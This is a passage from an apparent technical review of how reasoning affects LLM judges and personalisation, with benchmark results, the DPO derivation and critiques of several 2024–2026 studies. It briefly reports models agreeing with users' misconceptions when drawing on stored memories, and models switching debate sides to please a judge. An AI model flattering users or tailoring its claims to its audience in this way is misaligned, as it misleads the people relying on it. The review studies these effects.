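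The neutral answers also depended on the researchers offering neutrality as an option. Without it, GPT-4o still avoided taking sides on 89% of the questions of taste. But on questions with conflicting evidence on the web, the share of neutral answers fell from 85% to 31%. The role can also have the opposite effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral on 17% of ambiguous questions about what caused an event when it answered directly, and on 82% when it scored the two explanations separately.

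The side a model argues can also depend on its audience. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models chose which side of a question to defend, and they switched sides significantly more often when the prompt described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's original view. A model that predicts plays and skips has no judge to persuade, but its answer may similarly depend on whether the prompt casts it as an analyst, a critic or a salesperson.

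### Training on what viewers did

Since prompting helped so little, Ziabari and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the logs. They first used *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which adjusts a model to make the desired output for each input more likely. They trained one version to output only the label, "play" or "skip", and another to output a rationale followed by the label. A larger model wrote the rationales after the researchers gave it the viewer's actual choice.

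SFT trains the model only on good answers. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), uses a better and a worse answer to the same input and trains the model to favour the better one. For bare labels, the pair is the right label and the wrong one. For rationales, Ziabari and colleagues used the ability to argue for either outcome, which they had identified as a problem. They had the larger model argue for both outcomes, then marked the rationale that matched the viewer's action as better and the other as worse.

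Earlier methods did this in two stages, first training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed mathematically that one stage is enough.

1. Assume that every answer y to an input x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
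2. Reinforcement learning would look for the model π that earns the most reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The best such model gives each answer the probability π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Solving this for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The reward of an answer thus depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was.
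4. The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers to an input, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate, and no separate reward model.

Writing y_w for the better answer and y_l for the worse one, training minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

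When training starts, π and π_ref are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly influence the next adjustment most.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can improve even as the model becomes less likely to write the better one. For example, if the better rationale's probability falls by a fifth and the worse one's falls by four fifths, the gap widens and the loss improves. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of DPO called *likelihood displacement*, which researchers have linked to pairs of similar answers. Two rationales about the same viewer and the same titles may well be similar in the relevant sense.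 Bare labels should be safer, because when "play" and "skip" are the only likely answers, making one less likely makes the other more likely.

The table shows the relative change in macro-F1 over the untrained model with the simple prompt. The last two columns show how the researchers questioned the trained model.

| Training | Trained on | Asked for a label only | Asked to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
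| None | – | 0 | +4.21% |
| SFT | Labels | +12.23% | +11.09% |
| SFT | Rationales | −15.84% | +11.35% |
| DPO | Labels | +28.37% | +20.40% |
| DPO | Rationales | +23.35% | +23.56% |
| SFT, then DPO | Labels | +30.58% | +19.41% |
| SFT, then DPO | Rationales | +25.74% | +32.19% |

The best judge used both stages of training on rationales and reasoned before answering. It needed only text, yet it scored within 0.1% of the system Netflix already used for offline evaluation, which relies on a large set of hand-built features. It also predicted "play" and "skip" almost equally often. The limits worked out above put its macro-F1 between about 0.66 and 0.73. Both systems therefore get many rows wrong, perhaps because the log doesn't contain the reasons for the viewer's choice.

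### How much did the rationales help?

The same two stages of training on bare labels gave a lift of 30.58%, only slightly less than the 32.19% with rationales. In absolute terms, the gap is less than 0.01 of macro-F1, or eight or nine more correct predictions per 1,000 rows. If the two judges disagreed on a fifth of the rows, a test would need more than 10,000 rows to distinguish a gap this small from luck. The paper doesn't report the size of its test set or any margin of error.

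With only one stage of training, labels did slightly better than rationales. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from learning what viewers had done, and the study offers little evidence that rationales made predictions more accurate. Rationales may still be useful if a person needs to read the judge's reasons. Ziabari and colleagues present this as an advantage over the older system, and say the rationales show which parts of a viewer's history drove each prediction.

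The results don't fully support that claim. The judge trained on rationales kept a lift of 25.74% when it gave only a label, so it can make most of its improved predictions without writing any reasons. It also learned to write reasons from a model that had already been given the outcome and could have defended the opposite one just as fluently. The training may have taught the judge what the rationale for a correct prediction usually looks like, without making it base its predictions on the rationales it writes.

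The study also doesn't test whether training stopped bidirectional rationalisation. The trained judge makes better predictions, but the researchers didn't ask it to argue for both outcomes again, and it might still do so quite easily. Training gave it a reason to prefer one answer, namely that viewers with similar histories tended to behave that way.

Rationales look more useful in systems that make recommendations than in systems that judge them. In *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* (2026), a model that learned from rationales and wrote one before each recommendation picked the right item more often than versions that left out either step. In an eight-week live test, customers clicked on its recommendations 1.48 times as often as on those chosen by people, and 1.61 times as often as on those from a conventional system. But only the new system showed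 customers its reasons, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the explanations rather than better choices.

Relying on rationales can also make a recommender fragile. *Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation* (2026) gave a recommender a reference rationale and measured how often the right item appeared in its top five. Deleting the item's category from the rationale cut this rate from 11.7% to 5.4%, and deleting five random words cut it by 18.5%. The first drop is unsurprising because the category is a strong hint about the answer, but the second suggests that the model depended on the exact wording as well as the meaning.

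### Checking a rationale without a human reference

Nobody can write down the correct reasoning for another person's taste, so it is hard to judge whether a rationale is good. In *Leveraging LLM Reasoning Enhances Personalized Recommender Systems*, Tsai, Kraft and colleagues (2024) proposed Rec-SAVER, an early attempt to get around this problem, which generates its own reference rationales. Their task was to predict the one-to-five-star rating an Amazon customer would give a product.

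1. A language model receives the customer's past ratings and reviews, the new product and the rating that the customer gave it. It writes an explanation of that rating.
2. A program deletes sentences that give the answer away by mentioning "a rating of", "stars" or "scores".
3. The same model receives the history, the product and the remaining explanation, but not the rating, and predicts the rating.
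4. If the prediction is right, the explanation becomes a reference. Other models' reasoning then earns a score for how closely its words or meaning match the references.

To test these automatic scores, Tsai and colleagues had three people rate each of 100 pieces of reasoning. The scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.36 to 0.40 for coherence, but at only 0.02 to 0.25 for insight. The raters didn't agree closely with each other either, and their ratings of coherence had an average correlation of 0.37. Skipping the check in step 3 lowered the scores' correlations with coherence ratings to between 0.28 and 0.37, so the check helped a little.

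Step 3 of bidirectional rationalisation tests whether an explanation points towards the known rating, and an invented reason can do that as well as the real one. Someone might give *Top Gun* five stars because they like aeroplanes, Tom Cruise or action films, and a fluent explanation based on any of these would lead the model back to five stars. If the researchers had supplied one star by mistake, the model could probably have written an explanation that passed for that too. *Verifiable Reasoning for LLM-based Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a later system that checks a recommender's reasoning before it makes each recommendation, but it does this to improve the recommendation rather than to find out why the user wanted it.

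Training only on rationales that reached the right answer didn't reliably help, either. When Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on rationales for beauty products, it predicted whether a rating would be above three stars with 68% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 54% when they kept only the rationales that led to exactly the right rating, perhaps because this discarded so much of the training data.

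Reasoning helped far more in this study than it did at Netflix. Google's PaLM 2-M predicted customers' exact ratings of beauty products 23% of the time when it answered directly and 37% when it reasoned first. For films and television, accuracy rose from 29% to 40%. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The gains disappeared when the researchers removed the customers' written reviews. Even with reasoning, accuracy was then 21% for beauty products and 28% for films and television. Customers often say in a review why they liked something, which helps the model choose between rival explanations of the same purchase. The Netflix logs contained only titles, times and how long people watched.

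## Does reasoning help a model adapt its answers to one person?

*Personalisation* means adapting an output or a prediction to one user. A person's reviews and other writing show what they like and dislike, and how they express themselves. A model can use this to write the way the user writes or to choose the reply that suits them. If it knows nothing about the user, it may have to ask. Researchers have tested whether reasoning helps with each of these tasks, and the results depend a lot on how they measured success.

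### What counts as success

Tests of personalized writing usually compare a model's output with text the user actually wrote. In one task from LaMP, a widely used set of such tests, the model is given a news article and some of a journalist's past headlines, and has to write a headline for the article. It scores higher the closer its headline is to the journalist's real one. A common measure of closeness, ROUGE-1, counts the words the two texts share.

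Suppose the journalist wrote "Five cheap dinners for busy parents". The headline "Five busy dinners for cheap parents" would get a perfect score, because ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ignores their order. "Quick budget meals when you have kids" would get zero, though the journalist might have been happy with it. *MIRROR* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that several different texts can satisfy the same user, so a comparison with only one of them may miss good alternatives.

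Their own results show that two measures can move in opposite directions. Their training method raised a small model's ROUGE-1 score on headlines from 0.158 to 0.175. But an LLM judge, which compared the content and style of the model's headlines with the real ones, lowered the model's rating from 3.27 to 3.13 out of 10.

Word-overlap scores also depend on the length of the answer. In *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2025), models wrote titles for academic papers. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.469, while one with 32 billion scored 0.368. The larger model probably scored lower because its answers were twice as long (41 tokens against 19), not because it was worse at writing titles. Extra words that don't appear in the real title lower the score.

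In one kind of task, the model chooses which reply suits a described person, and it succeeds if it agrees with most of the human judges. In another, it has to question a simulated user who reveals preferences only when asked, and its final answer should be correct and fit those preferences. Researchers invented the person in both cases, so that person can't confirm whether the answer suits them.

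### Reasoning models against chat models

In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 8,298 choices between two answers. They expanded 20 real user profiles into 1,700 descriptions, covering topics such as work, personality, eating habits and travel, and used 200 of them in the test. Language models answered each question several times, with all, little or none of the description visible. Nine people then chose the answer that was most helpful and best suited the person, and the majority's choice became the gold label. Easy items compare a tailored answer with a generic one. Medium and hard items compare two similar answers, and the researchers dropped the pairs on which raters agreed least.

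The best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, matched the majority 79.9% of the time, and the best chat model, GPT-4.1, did so 80.0% of the time. Tao and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't improve personalisation. A fairer test compares each reasoning model with the most similar non-reasoning model.

| Reasoning model | Score | Ordinary relative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.4% | DeepSeek-V3 | 78.9% |
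| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 79.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 78.3% | Qwen2.5-32B | 77.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.7% | Qwen2.5-32B | 77.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76.1% | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0% |

The reasoning model scores higher in all five pairs, though in two of them the lead is only 0.1 points, or about eight items. So reasoning seems to help slightly or not at all here. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did worse than Qwen2.5-32B on questions written around a particular user (74.0% against 75.2%) but better on general questions (82.0% against 80.3%), so the paper's claim that it did worse holds only for the user-specific questions.

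Some of the items are also easy to get right without considering the person. On the easy user-specific items, always picking the reply that another model rated as more verbose is right 84% of the time, while most leading models scored around 90%.

Lai and colleagues tested each of two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with thinking switched on and off. The models wrote paper abstracts, product reviews and forum posts in the style of particular users. METEOR measures word overlap, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings.

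| Measure | 1.7B, off | 1.7B, on | 4B, off | 4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.266 | 0.291 | 0.333 | 0.322 |
| METEOR | 0.144 | 0.162 | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| BERTScore | 0.838 | 0.835 | 0.847 | 0.834 |

Thinking raised the smaller model's word overlap and slightly lowered its BERTScore. It lowered the larger model's averages on BERTScore and both measures of word overlap, although that model's forum posts improved on the two overlap measures. All three measures compare the output with a single text by the user, so a lower score could mean that thinking made the writing worse or only made it different.

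Surveys avoid this problem, because the right answer is whatever the person ticked. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted individual people's answers, and thinking changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points. But it raised the correlation between predicted and real answers when the models had the most information about a person, in one case from 0.504 to 0.590. Thinking also made each prediction take 3 to 21 times as long.

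### Do reasoning models neglect a person's history?

Luo and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a reasoning version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They used seven LaMP tasks and 200 users, and a search program picked the user's past texts most relevant to each request. With one past text in the prompt, the reasoning model did better on four tasks and the ordinary model on three. With four texts, the ordinary model did better on five tasks, worse on one and equally well on one. On the task of sorting news articles into categories, going from one text to four raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 64.0% to 79.5% but left the reasoning model's at about 70%.

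The paper identifies three weaknesses as the cause and tries to measure each. The first is that reasoning models, which are used to problems with one solution, explore too few ideas about what a user might want. As evidence, the paper counts words such as "wait", "maybe" and "but", which appeared 15.9 times per 1,000 words of reasoning. This count measures how often the model interrupted itself, which could equally indicate too much exploration. The paper later calls the problem "undirected exploration", which fits the count better.

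Poor formatting is easier to measure, but it probably explains little of the gap in accuracy. On four tasks with fixed labels, the reasoning model gave something other than a bare label 33.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the ordinary model. On a task about choosing citations, however, the reasoning model broke the format in 51% of its answers and got 71.2% right, so the scoring must have accepted many badly formatted answers. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Qwen broke the format only 6.3% of the time, so the problem isn't common to all reasoning models.

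The third weakness is poor use of the retrieved texts. In 97.4% of cases, the reasoning never mentioned the user's profile or intentions. But a model can learn from examples without mentioning them, and giving the reasoning model four past texts raised its accuracy on citations from 46.5% to 71.2%.

To address these problems, Luo and colleagues propose R2P, which needs no further training. The model follows a template in the prompt: it works out what the request requires, describes the user from their past texts, and then answers. The system afterwards checks that the reasoning covered every step. If the model skipped describing the user, the system adds the sentence "Wait, let me analyze the user profile" and has it continue. The model produces two candidate answers this way, then writes its final answer from a new prompt containing both.

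The table shows the results with four past texts. Lower is better for product ratings, and higher is better for everything else.

| Task | Ordinary Llama | Reasoning model | Reasoning model with R2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (accuracy) | 76.0% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| News categories (accuracy) | 79.5% | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Film tags (accuracy) | 45.5% | 40.3% | 42.7% |
| Product ratings (average error in stars) | 0.280 | 0.325 | 0.257 |
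| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.179 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.304 | 0.413 | 0.429 |

R2P improved the reasoning model on all six tasks, but ordinary Llama, which did no reasoning, still did better on four of them. Llama's low score on paper titles may also be due to length, because its titles averaged 94 tokens. R2P also only partly fixed the model's neglect of the user. In a rerun, the template and the check together cut the share of reasoning that never mentioned the user from 95.9% to 79.3%.

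The gains on other models are uncertain. The paper reports that the template and the check raised a 7B Qwen reasoning model's accuracy on citations from 67.5% to 74.7%, a gain of 7.2 points. But the earlier table that the paper cites as the source of the starting figure gives 72.3%, which would make the gain 2.4 points.

Reasoning mostly doesn't make larger models worse at adapting to one person. Luo and colleagues tested reasoning versions of Qwen in four sizes, giving them four of a person's past texts. The reasoning versions did worse than ordinary Qwen on six of the seven tasks at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but better on five of seven at 14 and 32 billion, though some of these leads were tiny. The paper's main comparison, between two 8B models, makes reasoning look worse than it does at the larger sizes.

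### Asking a stranger what they want

A model has no past texts to retrieve for a new user. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find out what such a user wants by asking questions. They turned ten existing benchmarks, from competition mathematics to social common sense, into conversations.

1. A language model invents 100 people, each with a background, a personality and some areas of expertise.
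2. For each pairing of a person with a problem, a language model decides which features of an answer matter to that person. Someone asking about their own illness might want plain language and reassurance, while the same person studying for an exam might want technical terms. Each feature gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
3. A language model writes a marking guide for each feature, with scores from 1 to 5.
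4. The model under test receives the problem and can ask questions for up to five turns. A simulated user answers truthfully but volunteers nothing.
5. The model gives its final answer, which earns one score for correctness and another for its fit to the person's preferences.

The score for fit, PrefAlign, is a weighted average:

PrefAlign = Σ wⱼ × gⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j and gⱼ is the answer's score on it. If plain language has a weight of 0.7 and reassurance 0.3, an answer that scores 4 for plain language and 2 for reassurance gets 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4.

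Li and colleagues ran each of 21 models in three conditions. In the *baseline* condition, the model saw only the problem. In *discovery*, it had to ask about the user's preferences, and in the *oracle* condition, it received all of them at the start. A second score shows how much of the possible improvement the model achieved by asking:

NormAlign = 100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

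A model that scores 3.0 in the baseline, 4.0 with the oracle and 3.2 after asking gets 20. If it scores 2.9 after asking, it gets −10. When the oracle barely improves on the baseline, the formula divides by a very small number, so extreme values need careful interpretation.

NormAlign was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29%), meaning that the model's attempt to adapt its answers made them suit the user less well. Models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better (a correlation of 0.445).

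Adapting also lowered average accuracy, from 65.2% in the baseline to 61.8% with the oracle and 60.1% in discovery. Two thirds of the drop occurred even when the model knew the preferences from the start, so the conversation can't be the main cause. Accuracy fell by 12.1% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and rose by 5.4% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. It fell by 3.5% across mathematical tasks and rose by 3.1% across social ones.

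The 21 models adapted to users about as well on competition mathematics as on social questions. Their average NormAlign score, which measures fit to the user, was 11.9 on AIME and 10.1 on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning. However, they made more mathematical mistakes when they adapted.

Like Dong and colleagues, Li and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics is the cause. They think it makes models rely on a few well-rewarded ways of solving a problem, so they fail when a user needs a different one, such as a solution without calculus. The experiment doesn't test this, since it doesn't compare a model before and after such training. A good mathematician would also make more mistakes if they had to avoid calculus, so the training may not be the cause. A model could perhaps keep its accuracy by solving the problem in its usual way and then rewriting the solution for the user.

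The results for individual models don't clearly show that reasoning helps either. Averaged over the ten benchmarks, the NormAlign scores of OpenAI's reasoning models ranged from −9.0 for o3-mini to 19.8 for o4-mini. Among its non-reasoning models, GPT-4o scored 12.7 and GPT-4.1 scored −5.8. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older non-reasoning model, had the highest average, 22.7.

The invented preferences may not match those of real users. Three people judged which features mattered in 20 of the scenarios, and the language model's choices agreed with the majority only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could therefore lose points for leaving out something that a real user wouldn't have cared about.

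### Training a model to reason about the user

*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) trained models to reason about one particular person. It used the debate forum ChangeMyView because users there can mark a reply that changed their mind. The model reads a post and its replies and has to rank the persuasive reply highest. The test has 133 such rankings for 41 post authors, and the researchers had 7,514 earlier conversations for training. They first fine-tuned a small set of extra parameters for each author, then produced examples of reasoning.

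1. The fine-tuned model writes a summary of the author.
2. It ranks replies from the author's past conversations, and the researchers keep the cases it gets right.
3. The original model receives the summary, the past conversation and the correct answer, and writes reasoning that connects them.
4. The researchers discard any reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.
5. The author's fine-tuned model trains on what is left, learning to describe the author and reason before it answers.

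The table shows the average of four ranking measures, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | No personalisation | Fine-tuned on the author | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.4 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 31.2 | 34.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 25.6 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9 | 30.2 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.2 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
| Phi-4 | 29.6 | 31.1 | 35.2 |

PRIME beat the models without personalisation by 5.4 points on average. Fine-tuning on the author's history accounted for 3.6 of those points, so the reasoning added about 1.8, but it didn't help the smallest model. Generic reasoning did worse, and models trained on R1's output often scored below ordinary models that answered without reasoning first.

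On LaMP, adding PRIME's personalised reasoning to the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy on citations from 46.3% to 54.5% and improved results on headlines, but worsened them on product ratings and paper titles. More data from other users helped more than this reasoning did. OPPU, an earlier method that doesn't use the reasoning but learns from about 100 times as much data from other users, beat PRIME on every task and reached 79.7% on citations.

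Zhang and colleagues also swapped each author's profile for someone else's to test whether PRIME depended on the person. Performance fell with every substitute, and most with the profile of the most similar author. They suggest that a similar profile makes the model confidently apply the wrong preferences, whereas a very different one has little influence. Even with a dissimilar author's profile, PRIME did better than no personalisation, so part of its gain doesn't come from knowing the user.

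For longer texts, the timing of the reasoning may matter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Think-While-Generating*, argue that a plan made in advance has to cover the whole text, although writers' ideas change as they go. Their system, FlyThinker, runs two models side by side. While one writes a token, the other reads the text so far and prepares guidance for the next. This guidance is a list of numbers instead of words, so it is reasoning in a looser sense than elsewhere in this field, and nobody can read it. The system adds it to the numbers that represent the latest token:

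input = e(y) + λr

Here e(y) represents the token, r is the guidance, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Because the two models run at the same time, FlyThinker generates text almost as fast as a model that doesn't reason.

Wang and colleagues trained every method in the table on users' texts, starting from Qwen2.5-3B. The scores are ROUGE-1.

| Method | Product reviews | Abstracts | Forum posts |
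|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no reasoning | 0.355 | 0.360 | 0.292 |
| Written reasoning first | 0.347 | 0.369 | 0.285 |
| Numerical reasoning first | 0.338 | 0.354 | 0.279 |
| FlyThinker | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.314 |

Written reasoning did worse than plain fine-tuning on two of the three tasks, and numerical reasoning did worse on all three when it came before the text. FlyThinker did best throughout, and its advantage was largest later in the text, where the other methods drifted from the user's own version. However, FlyThinker trains an extra model, so some of its gain may come from the added capacity. A second model half the size worked nearly as well, but one with 0.5 billion parameters did clearly worse.

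### Is reasoning itself to blame?

Generic reasoning did poorly in both the R2P and PRIME studies, but improved when the researchers directed it at the user. This suggests that models have learned to reason about other things, rather than that reasoning is unsuited to personalisation. Some of the improvement came from prompting alone. When Zhang and colleagues prompted ordinary models to think about the user, results improved on every measure but one, and the models did better than those trained on R1's output.

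*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) offers similar evidence. A model that learned to reason about what a computer user would do next scored 0.38, and a version trained without reasoning scored 0.30. But this comparison covered only five users, and the model also used its reasoning to search their past activity, so removing the reasoning changed the search results.

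Training on the right task isn't always enough, though. Wang and colleagues' model with written reasoning had learned from users' own texts but still did worse than plain fine-tuning on reviews and forum posts. At Netflix, a model trained on rationales predicted plays and skips hardly any better than one trained on labels alone. General ability doesn't seem to be enough either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that larger reward models weren't reliably better at judging what suits an individual, and argues that they need training designed for this. Greater attention to the user also carries a risk, since models that followed instructions more closely in *BenchPreS* (2026) also applied stored preferences more often where they didn't belong.

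Researchers could test whether reasoning itself makes personalisation worse, or whether the cause is training models to reason about mathematics. They could train one copy of a model to reason about mathematics and another to reason about users, using the same method and amount of data, then test both on personalisation with reasoning switched on and off. If reasoning hurt only the copy trained on mathematics, the cause would be the training, and if it hurt both, the cause would be reasoning itself.

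## Can information about a user distort a model's reasoning?

An assistant that remembers a user can tailor its answers, but it also carries facts about the user into conversations where they don't matter. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude extract short statements from past chats, for example "the user is vegetarian". *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many assistants then put these statements into the *system prompt*, the text a model receives before the user's message. A question about a tax return can therefore reach the model together with facts about the user's diet, job and health.

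When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether information about the user made the model's answer less accurate. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) used such questions with simulated users who held a misconception, and found that models agreed with the misconception more often when they worked from stored memories than from the chat history. But a question about how to handle a quarrel with a colleague has no known answer. A model might recommend a formal complaint, but suggest a friendly chat if it has a stored memory about the user. The user would see only one of these recommendations, and both could be sensible.

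### Comparing two chains of reasoning

Subjective tasks have no answer key, so *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reasoning with and without a fact about the user.

1. They collect questions that call for judgement, have no single correct answer and don't depend on who is asking. After screening by a language model and human annotators, 422 remained, on subjects such as careers, money and everyday ethics.
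2. The model under test writes its reasoning as separate steps, then answers.
3. It does this again with a line about the user in front of the question, such as "I am a teacher" or "I use a wheelchair".
4. Another model, Qwen3-235B, assigns every step to one of 11 value categories, such as "efficiency and resource optimization" or "cultural respect and tradition". The categories belong to four groups: social, practical, protective and personal values.
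5. The researchers calculate how much the two sequences of categories differ, which they call *drift*.

They use two measures of drift, both running from 0 to 1. *Dynamic time warping* (DTW) lines up the sequences in order, and lets one step match several neighbouring steps in the other sequence. Each mismatched pair costs 1. For sequences of n and m steps,

DTW = lowest possible total cost / max(n, m)

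The second measure, SRI, is an average of two parts:

SRI = ½ × edit distance / max(n, m) + ½ × JSD

Edit distance counts the steps one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. The Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD) compares how often each category appears, regardless of order.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a gentle way to suggest that a man with thinning hair should shave his head. Without a memory, all three reasoning steps fell under "cultural respect and tradition". Adding the memory "I have a distinctive nose" moved the third step to "social equity and justice". One of the three pairs of steps no longer matches, so the edit distance is 1 and DTW is 1/3, or 0.33. The share of steps about cultural respect fell from 100% to 67%, which gives a JSD of 0.44. SRI is therefore ½ × 0.33 + ½ × 0.44 = 0.39.

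### How much drift is normal?

A model's reasoning drifts a little from run to run, even when nothing about the user has changed. To estimate this noise, Fang and colleagues measured drift with no added text and with additions that carry no content, such as a blank space, an ellipsis or "Hi." These additions raised drift, as measured by DTW, by 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2% for Qwen3-4B, but neither increase was statistically significant. Descriptions of major life events, such as a bereavement or losing a job, raised it by 78% for Claude and 23% for Qwen.

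The main experiment covered ten kinds of attribute: gender, trans status, sexual orientation, age, occupation, appearance, disability, education, physical traits and socioeconomic status. All ten produced significantly more drift than the noise floor in all four models. The researchers measured effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On SRI, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 for Qwen3-4B, 0.77 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.35 to 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B. They call these effects medium to large, but the values for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B are below 0.5, the usual threshold for a medium effect. Trans status and disability usually caused the most drift, while education and age tended to cause less.

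However, a blank space is a weak comparison for a sentence about a person. The experiment had no neutral sentences such as "My car is blue", which might change the reasoning just as much as "I am a teacher". Drift also rose with the length of the added text, from empty additions of a few characters, to attributes that mostly took one sentence, to life events that took several. The results show that an irrelevant line about the user changes the reasoning, but not that the user's identity is the cause.

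### When drift is misleading

Another example in the paper looks like a clear case of distortion. A user asks whether it was wrong to ask a new neighbour if her African children were adopted. The model first answered that it may have been inappropriate. When given the memory "I describe myself as conventionally attractive", it answered that the user was "not necessarily wrong", although the user's looks have no bearing on the question.

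All three reasoning steps changed category, so the drift was 1, the maximum. Yet both versions of the reasoning made much the same points, that adoption is a sensitive subject and that the question could seem intrusive. After training to reduce drift, the model returned to its original verdict and the drift fell to 0. But its reasoning now included speculation that an attractive user "may have felt a need to assess the neighbor's family dynamics", which most readers would call more distracted than before.

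The answer without the memory isn't always better. In the example about thinning hair, only the answer generated without the irrelevant fact about the user's nose included the false claim that shaving one's head can reduce hair loss.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the labelling. The paper's main text reports that different labelling models agreed on over 83% of steps on average, but its appendix gives 75% to 80% for the three pairs. The researchers also rewrote the category definitions to check whether the wording affected the labels. Their new definition of social values describes advice that adapts to circumstances, which is a different idea, but Qwen3-235B's labels stayed the same 89% of the time. The model may have relied more on the category names than on the definitions.

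### Training against drift

Fang and colleagues tried two remedies on three small models. The first was GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. They rewarded the models for matching the value categories of a good reference answer and for keeping to the step format. The second was DPO, using pairs in which the better answer was helpful and recognised that the attribute was irrelevant. The table shows DTW for the best version of each.

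| Model | Untrained | Best GRPO | Best DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.242 | 0.224 | 0.204 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.249 | 0.215 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.309 | 0.186 | 0.223 |

The best method for each model cut drift by 14% to 40%. With GRPO, much of the gain came from the format reward. Rewarding Qwen3-4B only for a low DTW reduced its DTW from 0.242 to 0.239, while adding the format reward reduced it to 0.229.

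The researchers also asked people whether the attribute had influenced the reasoning. DPO raised the share of undistracted answers by 3 to 12 points, depending on the model. GRPO lowered it by 15 points for Phi-4-mini, although both versions of GRPO had reduced that model's drift. A lower drift score is therefore not enough to show that a model has stopped using irrelevant information.

### Can models ignore a preference?

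A more direct test is to decide in advance whether a fact about the user should matter. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan et al., 2026) does this with a benchmark called RPEval, which pairs everyday requests with stored preferences and gives each pair one of three labels. If a user asks where to eat on holiday, being vegetarian should *dominate* the answer, a liking for spicy food should *support* it alongside general suggestions, and the model should *ignore* a habit of eating fast food on workdays.

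GPT-4.1 wrote the requests and preferences, and human annotators checked the 953 pairs in the test set. Annotators who disagreed with the model's label saw its rationale and could change their minds. The researchers dropped the pairs that remained in dispute, so the test leaves out the most debatable cases.

When people chose among the three labels, they recognised 86% of the preferences to ignore. DeepSeek-V3 recognised 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%. Guessing would give 33%. The larger models did even worse when writing replies. With a plain prompt, they properly ignored an irrelevant preference in only 2% to 7% of cases, compared with 46% for Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, a parent who liked high-protein food asked for dishes for a child who had started to like vegetables, and GPT-4.1 suggested chicken rolls and a beef salad. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models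 are worse at ignoring preferences. The written replies support this, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, was the worst at choosing labels.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats the wording of a request as evidence of what the user wants. By Bayes' rule,

P(aim | request, memory) ∝ P(request | aim, memory) × P(aim | memory)

Suppose a user who likes strong rhythms asks for something to help them sleep.

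1. For each of the three labels, the model imagines how the user would have phrased a request with that aim, and ranks the labels by how close the imagined request is to the real one. Somebody who wanted dance music would hardly mention sleep, so "ignore" ranks first.
2. The model ranks the labels again by how likely a user with this preference is to have each aim.
3. The system adds the two ranks and picks the label with the lowest total, choosing at random if there is a tie.
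4. The model writes a reply that follows the chosen label.

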